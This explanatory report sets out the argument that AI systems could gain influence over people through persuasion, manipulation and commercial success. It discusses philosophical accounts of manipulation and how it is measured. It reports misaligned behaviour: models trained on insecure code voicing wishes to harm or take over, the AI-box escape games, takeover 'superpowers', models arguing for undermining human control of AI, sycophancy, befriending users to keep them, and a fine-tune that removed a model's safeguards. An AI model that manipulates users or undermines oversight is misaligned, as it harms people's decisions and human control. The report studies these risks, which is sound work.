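# How AI systems could gain influence over people through persuasion, manipulation and commercial success

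## The argument in outline

An AI system has influence when it can change what people believe, decide or do, whether in a single conversation or through a lasting position of trust. These systems are mostly chatbots and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people consult about their work, health, money and politics. They have spread quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year before.

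One argument in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI, is that AI systems could gain a great deal of influence before anyone can tell what goals lie behind their advice. The argument depends on people liking and trusting AI products whose answers are biased in ways that nobody can fully explain. Some versions also include robots, hacking and machines vastly cleverer than people, but the argument does not depend on any of these.

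### Where a language model's leans come from

Each of these assistants is built on a language model, a program that predicts text. The model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, the network is given billions of passages of text and predicts how each one continues. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction closer. This goes on for weeks or months. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and *The persona selection model*, a short explainer from Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses the word "grown" for this process, in contrast to ordinary programming.

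A language model needs more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. A plausible continuation has to reflect what each of them wants and knows, and the model in the example had David write a lukewarm reference. The same ability lets a model play an assistant. Developers give it a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's lines.

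Post-training turns the pretrained model into a product. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies, collect people's ratings of its answers, and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This gives the model a manner, perhaps warm, cautious or brisk, and a set of leans. A lean is the option or view a model favours where more than one is defensible, such as one of two reasonable diets or one side of a policy dispute. Developers choose some leans on purpose, but others are accidental. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating the people who give the feedback.

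Marks and colleagues describe a stranger kind of accident. In experiments, models trained to write insecure code then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the coding tasks had no apparent connection with either. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that training strengthens whatever sort of character would plausibly have written the code, and a saboteur is more likely to have written it than a helpful engineer. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user openly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect. So a developer can know all the training examples and still be wrong about what the model learned from them.

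The developer can't simply look the answer up either. A programmer can find out why a shopping site puts one product first by reading the line of code that sorts the list, but a language model has an enormous number of weights and no such line to read. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter, because its reply is also predicted text. When researchers gave a Claude model the opening words of a thought about its secret goal, it completed them with a plan to make paperclips, a stock motif in stories about AI catastrophe. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had given the model that aim, and think the motif came from the text it was trained on. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining the computations inside it, but Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood".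 Anthropic writes of the assistant character it trains that "even those of us shaping it don't fully know" who it is.

### Routes to influence, and whose purpose it serves

Persuasion is any attempt, fair or unfair, to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. For example, a woman asks an AI assistant whether to move her savings from one fund to another. The assistant sets out the fees and past returns of both, and she checks them before moving the money. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, though philosophers dispute exactly where it begins. The assistant would be manipulating the woman if it played on her fear of a poor old age and left out one fund's higher fee.

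The third way AI systems could gain influence is through commercial success, which involves hardly any argument. A product attracts users, they come to rely on it, and its leanings carry over into their decisions. For example, a woman who has used an assistant for three years, and found it right about her tax return and her boiler, buys a fund when the assistant suggests it.

Commercial success is the easiest of these routes to overlook, because no single conversation has to contain anything objectionable and the effect on each person can be very small. If 700 million people each asked an assistant about one decision a week, a bias that changed one decision in a hundred would change seven million decisions a week.

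In practice, these routes overlap. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at Britain's AI Security Institute, Gausen also counts changes in people's feelings as influence, and describes systems that encourage users to treat them as social partners. Such a system can use the resulting rapport, and what it has learned about the user, to persuade more effectively.

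Any of these routes can serve the purposes of a person or company. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists people who turn their AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) on other people, as well as advertisers, platform operators and developers, who can shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives the example of a romantic chatbot that, when its user asks what to get for dinner, names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the companies that build and control persuasive systems could gain leverage themselves, even if every campaign had equal access to those systems.

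The system may instead have a purpose of its own. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and influence over people would help with almost any such goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would need humans to act for it in the physical world. It might only nudge someone who is choosing between two actions towards the one that suits its plan. *AI Deception* (2023) borrows a distinction from politics between soft power, which works by appeal and prestige, and hard power, which works by coercion. A popular assistant or companion would have soft power.

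Researchers still disagree about whether current AI systems have goals of their own in any serious sense. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing pictures without deciding between them. In one, the network is a kind of simulation engine, and the only goals belong to the assistant character it simulates. In the other, the network has its own aims and uses the assistant as a mask. If the second picture is right, the assistant's good behavior is only weak evidence that the system as a whole is well behaved.

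The two cases need separate evidence. A political campaign that wins votes with a chatbot shows that AI persuasion works, but provides no evidence about whether chatbots have aims. The cases also need different remedies. A law can require a company to disclose paid recommendations, while a system's own goal has to be found before anyone can act on it. Some influence fits neither case. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, the company's conversational model, was sentient. Google did not intend to persuade him of this, and for such reasons *Artificial Influence* defines AI persuasion without requiring intent.

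### From the AI box to the present

The idea is older than today's chatbots. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought developers could contain a dangerous AI by sealing it in a computer with only a text channel to the outside. Yudkowsky replied that a mind well beyond the human level would talk its keeper into letting it out. He offered to play the AI himself, in a private chat of at least two hours, against a sceptic who could keep saying no. He won twice that year, for stakes of $10 and $20, and then, by his account in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, won one and lost two of three further games for larger sums. The players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right for five games in which a human played the AI. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom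 called the ability "social manipulation" and listed it among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives its uses as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging desired courses of action. The list also included economic productivity, as a way to earn money for the takeover, which is an early version of the commercial route. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Later writers considered less extreme abilities. Kaj Sotala argued in 2018, as *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) recounts, that manipulating a small number of people could be catastrophic if they held positions of power. *Artificial Influence* was already concerned with companion apps and recommendation algorithms, and by June 2026 *AI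 out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* presented superiority over human experts as an experimental finding.

### The six premises

The present-day argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems can change what people believe and do.
2. They can do so in ordinary use, outside experiments.
3. Commercial success spreads the systems that win users, and the influence gained in this way is hard to withdraw.
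4. Nobody can yet reliably read the goals behind a system's leans.
5. Those leans could serve goals that people would not endorse, and do so consistently enough to add up.
6. This problem therefore arrives before other safety problems, and may hamper their solution.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical claims about people and systems that exist now, and experiments or records of use can count for or against them. Premises 5 and 6 are forecasts. Premise 3 is partly empirical and partly a forecast. User numbers can show which products spread, but the claim that their influence is hard to withdraw is largely a prediction about what would happen if companies or governments tried to withdraw it.

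The argument can also fail in part. If premise 5 is false, AI systems may become enormously influential but do little harm, as a good encyclopaedia does. If premise 4 stops being true, inspectors could examine models' goals before release and reject models whose goals are bad. Someone who accepts every premise except premise 6 still has a real problem to deal with, but no reason to treat it as the top priority.

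The cleanest evidence on premise 1 comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign people either to talk with an AI system or to join a control group that does not, and the later difference between the groups' average beliefs measures the conversation's effect. They report this difference in percentage points or standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small compared with how much people ordinarily disagree. Gausen considers such trials the gold standard, above automated tests that score only a model's replies, because an argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already thought.

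Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Bengio and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, getting a message to people often costs more than producing it, and that people who hear several competing views may give less weight to any one of them. An assistant reaches people more easily because its users start the conversation, but they can still ignore what it tells them.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which is also the hardest to test. The word "consistently" matters because if a model favoured one party in this conversation and its rival in the next, the effects would largely cancel out. But a single set of weights can answer millions of people, and a bias in those weights can push all of them the same way. *Artificial Influence* warns that if most of a society's persuasive power belongs to machines, human beliefs may become highly correlated with the machines' beliefs,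 and depend on the few people who administer the machines or on the machines' own incentives. The premise covers both kinds of dependence, and a reader could find the first likely and the second far-fetched. On the second, Anthropic leaves open whether post-training gives a model goals beyond those of the character it plays. It adds that the scale of post-training increased substantially during 2025, and that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like the human characters they learned from.

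Premise 6, the conclusion, is a claim about the order of events. The people who have to solve the other problems of AI safety will be consulting AI systems while they do it. The engineers who decide whether a model is fit for release and the officials who write the rules may be taking advice from models whose leanings nobody has explained. Gausen calls influence "foundational" for the related reason that many other failures, such as a model's weights leaving its developer's control, could include a step where the system gets a person to do something. The researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Beth Barnes argued in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that persuasion should be taken seriously as an early danger.

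## What separates manipulation from persuasion

An assistant that changes millions of decisions may be helping people or exploiting them, depending largely on how it changes their minds. Philosophers developed the relevant distinctions to describe human manipulators, and AI researchers have borrowed them.

### Coercion, persuasion, deception and nudging

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines coercion as constraining people's options until their only rational course is the one the coercer intends. Someone robbed at gunpoint can still think clearly, but the only sensible thing to do is hand over the wallet.

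Persuasion acts on what a person believes, wants or feels. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts influence as persuasion only if the person could in theory resist it, and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. The person therefore has to be able to understand the evidence. If a sound argument is written in jargon the listener can't follow, El-Sayed and colleagues regard it as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

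Rational persuasion can still involve emotion. A photograph of a smoker's diseased lung may frighten people without telling them anything new, but fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) gives such graphic warnings as an example of non-rational influence that is not obviously manipulative.

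El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who wants their partner to clean the house and falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner then reasons well from a false premise. But a manipulator doesn't have to say anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who tries to keep someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes that happened recently.

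A nudge changes how a choice is presented in a way that predictably steers people, without removing any options or changing the financial incentives. Only some nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't object to nutrition labels, which help people think about what they eat. They find it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put the healthy food at eye level, because this is supposed to work without people noticing. Defenders of nudging reply that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia responds with the example of a packed subway train where passengers can't help bumping into each other, and one man deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. He isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a chatbot has to mention one option first, but its developer would still be responsible for deliberately putting the most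 profitable one there.

### Three accounts of manipulation

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. This is manipulation under almost any definition, but philosophers disagree about why.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They count an influence as covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. They argue that people live among countless influences without feeling manipulated because they can usually notice an influence and allow for it, which they can't do if it is hidden. This view is still current in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden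 from them.

Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the tactic and failed, but Janice's father doesn't try to hide anything. Klenk also objects that this view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. A car salesman's ploy would stop being manipulation as soon as the buyer saw through it, and governments might then find it easier to educate buyers than to restrain salesmen. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden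 influence would answer this second objection, but it would still exclude Janice's case.

The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses instead on the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. In a 1996 paper, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued that mental states have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does by giving Othello a false belief and an unwarranted jealousy. Some philosophers judge this shortfall by the manipulator's own standards, so a quack who sincerely recommends a useless remedy is mistaken but not manipulative. Others use an objective standard, under which the quack's sincerity is no excuse. The choice of standard matters a good deal for AI, since it is easier to check whether a user's belief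 is false than to find out what a model believes, if it believes anything.

Nagging is the standard counterexample. A teenager who nags for a phone needn't cause any false belief or misplaced emotion, and the parent knows what is going on. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader "Mistake Account", in which this kind of pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. That covers a parent who thinks the phone is a bad idea and gives in from exhaustion, but it doesn't obviously cover one who decides that giving in is worth it for a quiet house.

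Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a way to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether it shows the person any reasons for it. In Klenk's example, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the designers want only to increase use of the app, but not if they chose the reminders to show users why they might want to meditate. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later statement of the view, imagines a political trickster who discovers that voters are rational and well informed, and so switches to giving them good arguments. The trickster would still be manipulative, because he cares only about what works. By the same logic, a model trained only to change minds would be manipulating people even when it gave them excellent arguments, because it would have used bad ones if those had worked better.

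Klenk's account covers too much. People who wear a suit to a job interview to make an impression rarely ask whether the suit gives the employer a reason to hire them. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses dressing up as a counterexample to the broader theory that all non-rational influence is manipulation, but the example also counts against Klenk's account. Klenk accepts that very many ordinary sales would qualify as manipulation and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but it makes the word much less useful for identifying behaviour that developers ought to prevent.

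### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Process harm is the damage that the method of persuasion does to the person's ability to reason and decide for themselves. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can occur with or without outcome harm.

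Persuasion can be fair even when its outcome is terrible. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might go on to develop an eating disorder. Manipulation can also have a good outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. Irving probably did the right thing, yet it would have been better to help her without manipulating her. If so, manipulation is wrong in some way that doesn't depend on its results.

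El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because developers can do more about it. Before release, a developer can search a model's replies for invented dangers or attempts to make users doubt their grasp of reality. It is much harder to predict whether advice to count calories will reach someone who is already underweight. Akbulut and colleagues measure both kinds of harm, using manipulative cues in the model's replies as a proxy for process harm and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour for outcome harm. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines the manipulation it bans mainly by significant harm.

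Not everyone accepts that manipulation damages autonomy, roughly the capacity to run one's own life. Replying to Susser and colleagues, *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) argues that a loss of autonomy must be shown by empirical testing. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, points out that manipulated people still make their own choices. Both objections have some force against the more ambitious claims about autonomy, but less against the simpler idea that people decide worse when someone has distorted their understanding of the choice.

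### Whether a model can manipulate without intending to

Definitions of manipulation between people usually mention intention, and it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different screens and notifications on a website's users and keeps whichever version holds their attention longest. The algorithm could easily settle on messages that nobody chose deliberately but that would count as manipulative if someone had.

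Even for people, it is hard to say how much intention manipulation requires. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but it is natural to call her behaviour manipulative. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, requires only that a manipulator wants a certain result and is reckless about how to get it.

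Carroll and colleagues discuss incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four marks of manipulation by AI systems, and ask how to measure each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues look for such incentives in a diagram of causes and effects. The incentive exists if a path runs from the system's outputs, through the user's state of mind, to the system's reward. A video recommender rewarded for viewing time over many months has such a path, because a user who becomes hooked will watch more later. But an incentive doesn't prove that a system manipulates people, since training may never find the behaviour that would increase the reward. An incentive isn't strictly necessary for manipulation either, because a network with random weights could in principle produce manipulative text by chance.

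Carroll and colleagues define intent by behaviour. A system intends to do something if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its action will affect some objective. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious, and an experimenter can in principle test for intent by changing the circumstances. If a sales chatbot flatters a customer without effect and then switches to warning that stock is running out, it is adapting its behaviour to keep its influence, as one would expect of a system with a plan. However, there is no agreed way to measure intent or threshold for how much planning is enough.

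Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Hardly anyone understands how a language model works, not even its developers, so on a strict reading almost everything a chatbot does is covert. Asking people whether they noticed an influence can also prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

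To measure harm, a researcher has to compare what happened to people with what would have happened without the system. People's opinions change all the time, often for the better, and it is hard to know what a social media user would have believed with no recommendation algorithm, or with a different one. Not every influence is harmful, either. A program that chooses maths exercises for pupils would be useless if it didn't change what they believe. Any decision about which changes in political opinion are harmful will be controversial.

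Intent is hard to measure, but a definition that leaves it out can count unintended behavior as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that tries actions more or less at random during training and happens to do something covert, harmful and well rewarded. This behavior has the other three marks of manipulation, yet the system seems to have done it by accident.

Some researchers leave out intent and define manipulation by its effects alone. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes this approach for deception, which can then cover any output that is false or leads people to false beliefs. One advantage is that the definition covers harm that doesn't depend on intent, since someone who loses their savings through false advice loses the same amount whatever happened inside the model. Researchers can also measure false beliefs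 without settling whether models have minds. But the definition puts a model that invents a court case by mistake in the same category as one that lies whenever lying is rewarded.

Jones and Bergen therefore use "deception" broadly and reserve "strategic deception" for cases where the falsehoods depend on rewards or instructions. A strategically deceptive system can give the true answer, and does when it has an incentive to. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* takes a similar middle position, requiring influence to be non-accidental but not necessarily intentional. This seems the most sensible position for AI systems. A model can manipulate people without intending to in the human sense, provided its behaviour follows a pattern.

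### Five hard cases

The three accounts mostly agree about plain lies. They disagree about several things that chatbots can easily do.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about rent control, and it replies with eight true findings, all of them against rent control. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation probably applies if the chatbot poses as a neutral guide, because the selection is then hidden, but it doesn't if the website introduces the chatbot as the landlords' advocate. On Noggle's account, the reply is manipulation if the aim is to leave the tenant with a false picture of the evidence. Klenk's account is surprisingly lenient, because its test is whether the method reveals reasons *for* the desired conclusion. The eight findings do, and the definition doesn't require mentioning the reasons against. The chatbot would fail the test only if whoever chose the findings cared about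 nothing but their effect. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a way of altering the choice environment, a mechanism they assign an intermediate risk of harm. Jones and Bergen think there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation in the selective use of facts.

Suppose the chatbot sends sixty findings in two minutes, far more than the tenant can check. The tenant can see how many there are, so the influence is hidden only if they don't realise that they are being persuaded by the quantity itself. On Noggle's account, the tenant may end up far more confident than their understanding justifies, which is a fault even if the conclusion is correct. For Klenk, whether this is manipulation depends on why the chatbot sent so many. If it would have sent them whether or not the tenant could follow, it is careless in his sense, and the case resembles El-Sayed and colleagues'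 example of unintelligible jargon. An encyclopaedia also contains more facts than anyone can check. A tenant who can take the list away and look things up is in much the same position as the encyclopaedia's reader, unlike one who has to decide by the end of the chat.

The third case is an adviser who can't choose between two sound pension plans, flips a coin, and then argues honestly for the winner. (An experiment with analysts, discussed later, used a coin flip in a similar way.) Every reason the adviser gives is true and relevant, so on Klenk's account this is not manipulation. It is less clear whether it is manipulation on the hidden-influence account. A client who assumes the adviser preferred one plan on its merits doesn't know about the coin, but it is hard to say what weakness the adviser has exploited, unless trust counts as one. On Noggle's account, the client has a false belief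 about the adviser, though not about the pension. The political theorist Keith Dowding, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, would forbid persuaders to use reasons they don't accept themselves. That rule permits the adviser's argument, because the adviser accepts all of the reasons and doubts only that they settle the question.

This is the most innocent of the five cases and the closest to a language model's accidental lean. Chance sets that lean once, during training, and it then applies to every client in the country.

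A companion app tells a woman who has been away for a week that it missed her. El-Sayed and colleagues say that such statements always carry a risk of deception, because AI systems have no emotions. On Noggle's account, if the woman believes the app, her false belief is a fault. If she knows that it feels nothing but feels guilty for neglecting it, her guilt is also a fault, because it doesn't suit the situation. If she enjoys the greeting as she would enjoy a line in a play, there may be no fault. On the hidden-influence account, whether the greeting is manipulative depends largely on whether she realises that it is meant to bring her back. Klenk's account is the strictest in this case. If the company chose the greeting simply because it keeps people using the app, the greeting is manipulative even towards a user who sees through it.

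Finally, suppose an assistant recommends a vacuum cleaner because the manufacturer has paid for the mention. If the assistant doesn't disclose the payment, this is manipulation on all three accounts. The buyer doesn't know what is influencing the advice and wrongly believes the product was chosen on its merits, and the assistant would have recommended it whether or not there was a good reason to buy it. Even if the vacuum cleaner happens to be the best on the market, the recommendation is still manipulative, but it causes only process harm and no outcome harm.

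A clear label changes the first two verdicts, since the payment is no longer hidden and the buyer is no longer misled. Klenk's verdict stays the same if the company cares only about the sale. The disagreement resembles an older one about advertising. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) recall that defenders of advertising say it informs buyers, while critics such as Vance Packard have accused it of exploiting buyers' hidden weaknesses. A labelled recommendation could do either. Also, the intent in this case belongs to the company that sold the placement, and the model may only be following an instruction.

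### A working definition

From here on, this report uses "manipulation" in the broad sense given at the start, to mean persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This is close to Akbulut and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't require the influence to be deliberate, because then every judgment would depend on what a model intends. The influence doesn't have to be hidden or turn out badly, so Janice's father counts as a manipulator. An assistant that conceals a sponsor's payment also counts. A chatbot that presents itself as neutral while giving one side of the evidence counts too, because nothing prompts its users to look for the other side.

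The definition leaves out coercion, and its boundary is vague. People will disagree about when guilt or fear stops being a reasonable response and starts to displace thought. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that no definition could remove this vagueness, because manipulation is a cluster of features that a case may have more or less of.

More importantly, tests for manipulation would not detect the influence of a model that argues honestly for whatever it happens to favour. Such a model is not manipulating anyone, but it could shift the decisions of a whole population.

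## How manipulation by AI is measured

Researchers can test a model for manipulation by measuring its propensity or its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques under given conditions, which researchers can measure from its replies alone. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they interact with the model, compared with a control group, so measuring it requires human participants.

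Gausen lists five types of test in rough order of cost and difficulty: refusal tests, automated conversations with simulated users, red teaming, monitoring of real usage, and randomised trials with people. Refusal tests and simulated conversations are the most common, because researchers can rerun them regularly.

### Refusal tests and simulated users

In a refusal test, researchers send a model requests it should refuse and count how many it carries out. The test doesn't show what the model does unasked or whether its arguments would convince anyone.

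The Attempt to Persuade Eval, or APE, measures whether a model will argue for harmful positions. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* because earlier studies had tested whether models could change people's minds, but not whether they would try to do so on harmful topics. The test uses 600 statements in six categories: plain facts, harmless opinions ("Cake is better than pie"), controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, statements that undermine human control of AI, and incitements to obviously harmful acts such as abducting people for ransom.

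In Inspect Evals' *APE*, a ready-to-run version of the test, the model being tested is told to persuade a user of one of the statements. A second model plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. A third model marks whether each of the persuader's messages contains an attempt to persuade, and a fourth checks for refusals. The main result is the share of statements for which the persuader makes an attempt in its first message. APE therefore works much like a refusal test, even though it includes a simulated user.

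In the first results, from August 2025, even the cautious Claude Opus 4 argued for the obviously harmful statements about 30% of the time. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

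Gemini 3 Pro's result depended heavily on how long it was set to reason before answering. It argued for about 90% of the harmful statements when set to reason briefly, but only about 25% when set to reason at length. The category of statement matters too. Inspect Evals reran the test in March 2026 on three models from 2025, at a total cost of about $16. GPT-4.1 argued for 10% of the obviously harmful statements but 98% of those that undermine human control of AI, and Claude Sonnet 4 argued for 3% and 93%.

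APE counts every attempt at persuasion, honest or not, so it doesn't measure manipulation specifically. This hardly matters for abduction, since developers don't want the model to argue for it at all, but it matters more for the controversial statements, where a fair argument and a manipulative one get the same score.

DarkBench is closer to a test of manipulative technique. Its name comes from "dark patterns", a term for design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three other models grade the replies. They looked for six things:

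- favouring the developer's own products
- cultivating a false friendship to keep the user coming back
- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy
- claiming to be human or to have human feelings
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when asked only to summarise or rephrase it

On average the graders found one of these patterns in 48% of replies, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to bring out the behaviour, so these figures are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary conversation. The harmful-content category is also an awkward fit for a measure of manipulation, since a model that writes a misleading story on request isn't manipulating the person who requested it.

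*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues), a larger successor to DarkBench, tested nearly 40 models, none newer than 2025, on 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. It found dark patterns in about 28% of Chinese replies and 29% of English ones. In English, the rate ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on to 44% for Gemma 3 27B. Attempts to befriend and retain the user remained very common, at over 70% in both languages. The lower average doesn't show that models have improved since the first DarkBench, because the prompts and categories are different.

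Both teams tested models mostly through the interfaces that software developers use. Public chat products add hidden instructions, which Kran and colleagues acknowledge they could not test systematically. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit comparing the two kinds of access, notes that researchers almost never test the chat products.

### Why the automated tests disagree

If manipulativeness is a stable trait, different tests should rank models in roughly the same order. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) checked this by running six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one setting, the model sells a product to a scripted buyer who asks five factual questions, and a program compares each answer with the product's true record. In another, the model argues for a false claim before a jury of other models.

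Zaman and colleagues compared the rankings from the first five settings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The average correlation was 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sale. In the sale, manipulation depended mainly on how bad the product was, but in a game about sharing resources, the instructions given to the model mattered more.

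*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran adapted versions of nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. The eight reliable tests' rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.25. Among the five most advanced models, which regulators worry about most, the average correlation was zero.

Test scores combine how well a model can persuade with how willing it is to try. Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second in four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but last or second to last in all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of a game where the aim is to trick another model into saying a secret word.

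Some refusals are harder to spot. When Dementaviciute and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to write paragraphs supporting false claims, 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead. When it did argue for the falsehood, the simulated reader accepted it 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A very persuasive model with good safeguards can therefore get a low score, which offers little reassurance if someone removes the safeguards. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success, and point out that developers can measure ability by testing a model before its final safety training.

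### Red teaming and usage monitoring

In red teaming, experts try to make a model misbehave and change their approach as they learn what works. In 2025, for example, Kowal and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's safeguards by training it further on harmful examples. The original model had refused between 10% and 40% of the obviously harmful requests in APE, depending on the topic, but the altered version almost never refused. Such an attack can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

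Usage monitoring means analysing people's conversations with a released model. It covers real users with real problems, and a developer may have millions of conversations to study, as in the analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations discussed later. But monitoring has no control group. If a man ends a long chat determined to leave his job, researchers can't tell from the log whether he would have decided the same without the chat. Monitoring also begins only after release, when any harm may already have happened.

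### How propensity and efficacy can come apart

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly divide 3,000 people who oppose a new bus lane into three equal groups. One group talks to model A, another talks to model B, and a control group reads a leaflet. All three get arguments in favour of the bus lane.

| | Replies using a manipulative technique | People who end up in favour |
|---|---|---|
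| Model A | 40% | 250 of 1,000 |
| Model B | 10% | 350 of 1,000 |
| Leaflet | not measured | 200 of 1,000 |

Model A has four times the propensity of model B, but it wins over only 5 percentage points more people than the leaflet does, compared with 15 points more for model B. Perhaps model A irritates people by repeatedly predicting fatal accidents, while model B answers their questions about parking.

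A developer trying to remove manipulative behaviour should worry more about model A, but an official worried about influence over public opinion should worry more about model B. Model B's result doesn't show that it is good at manipulation. An efficacy score counts every change of mind, however the model caused it, and most of the people model B persuaded may have changed their minds for good reasons.

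### The Gemini 3 Pro trials

In trials published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy in Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people through paid online platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in each country.

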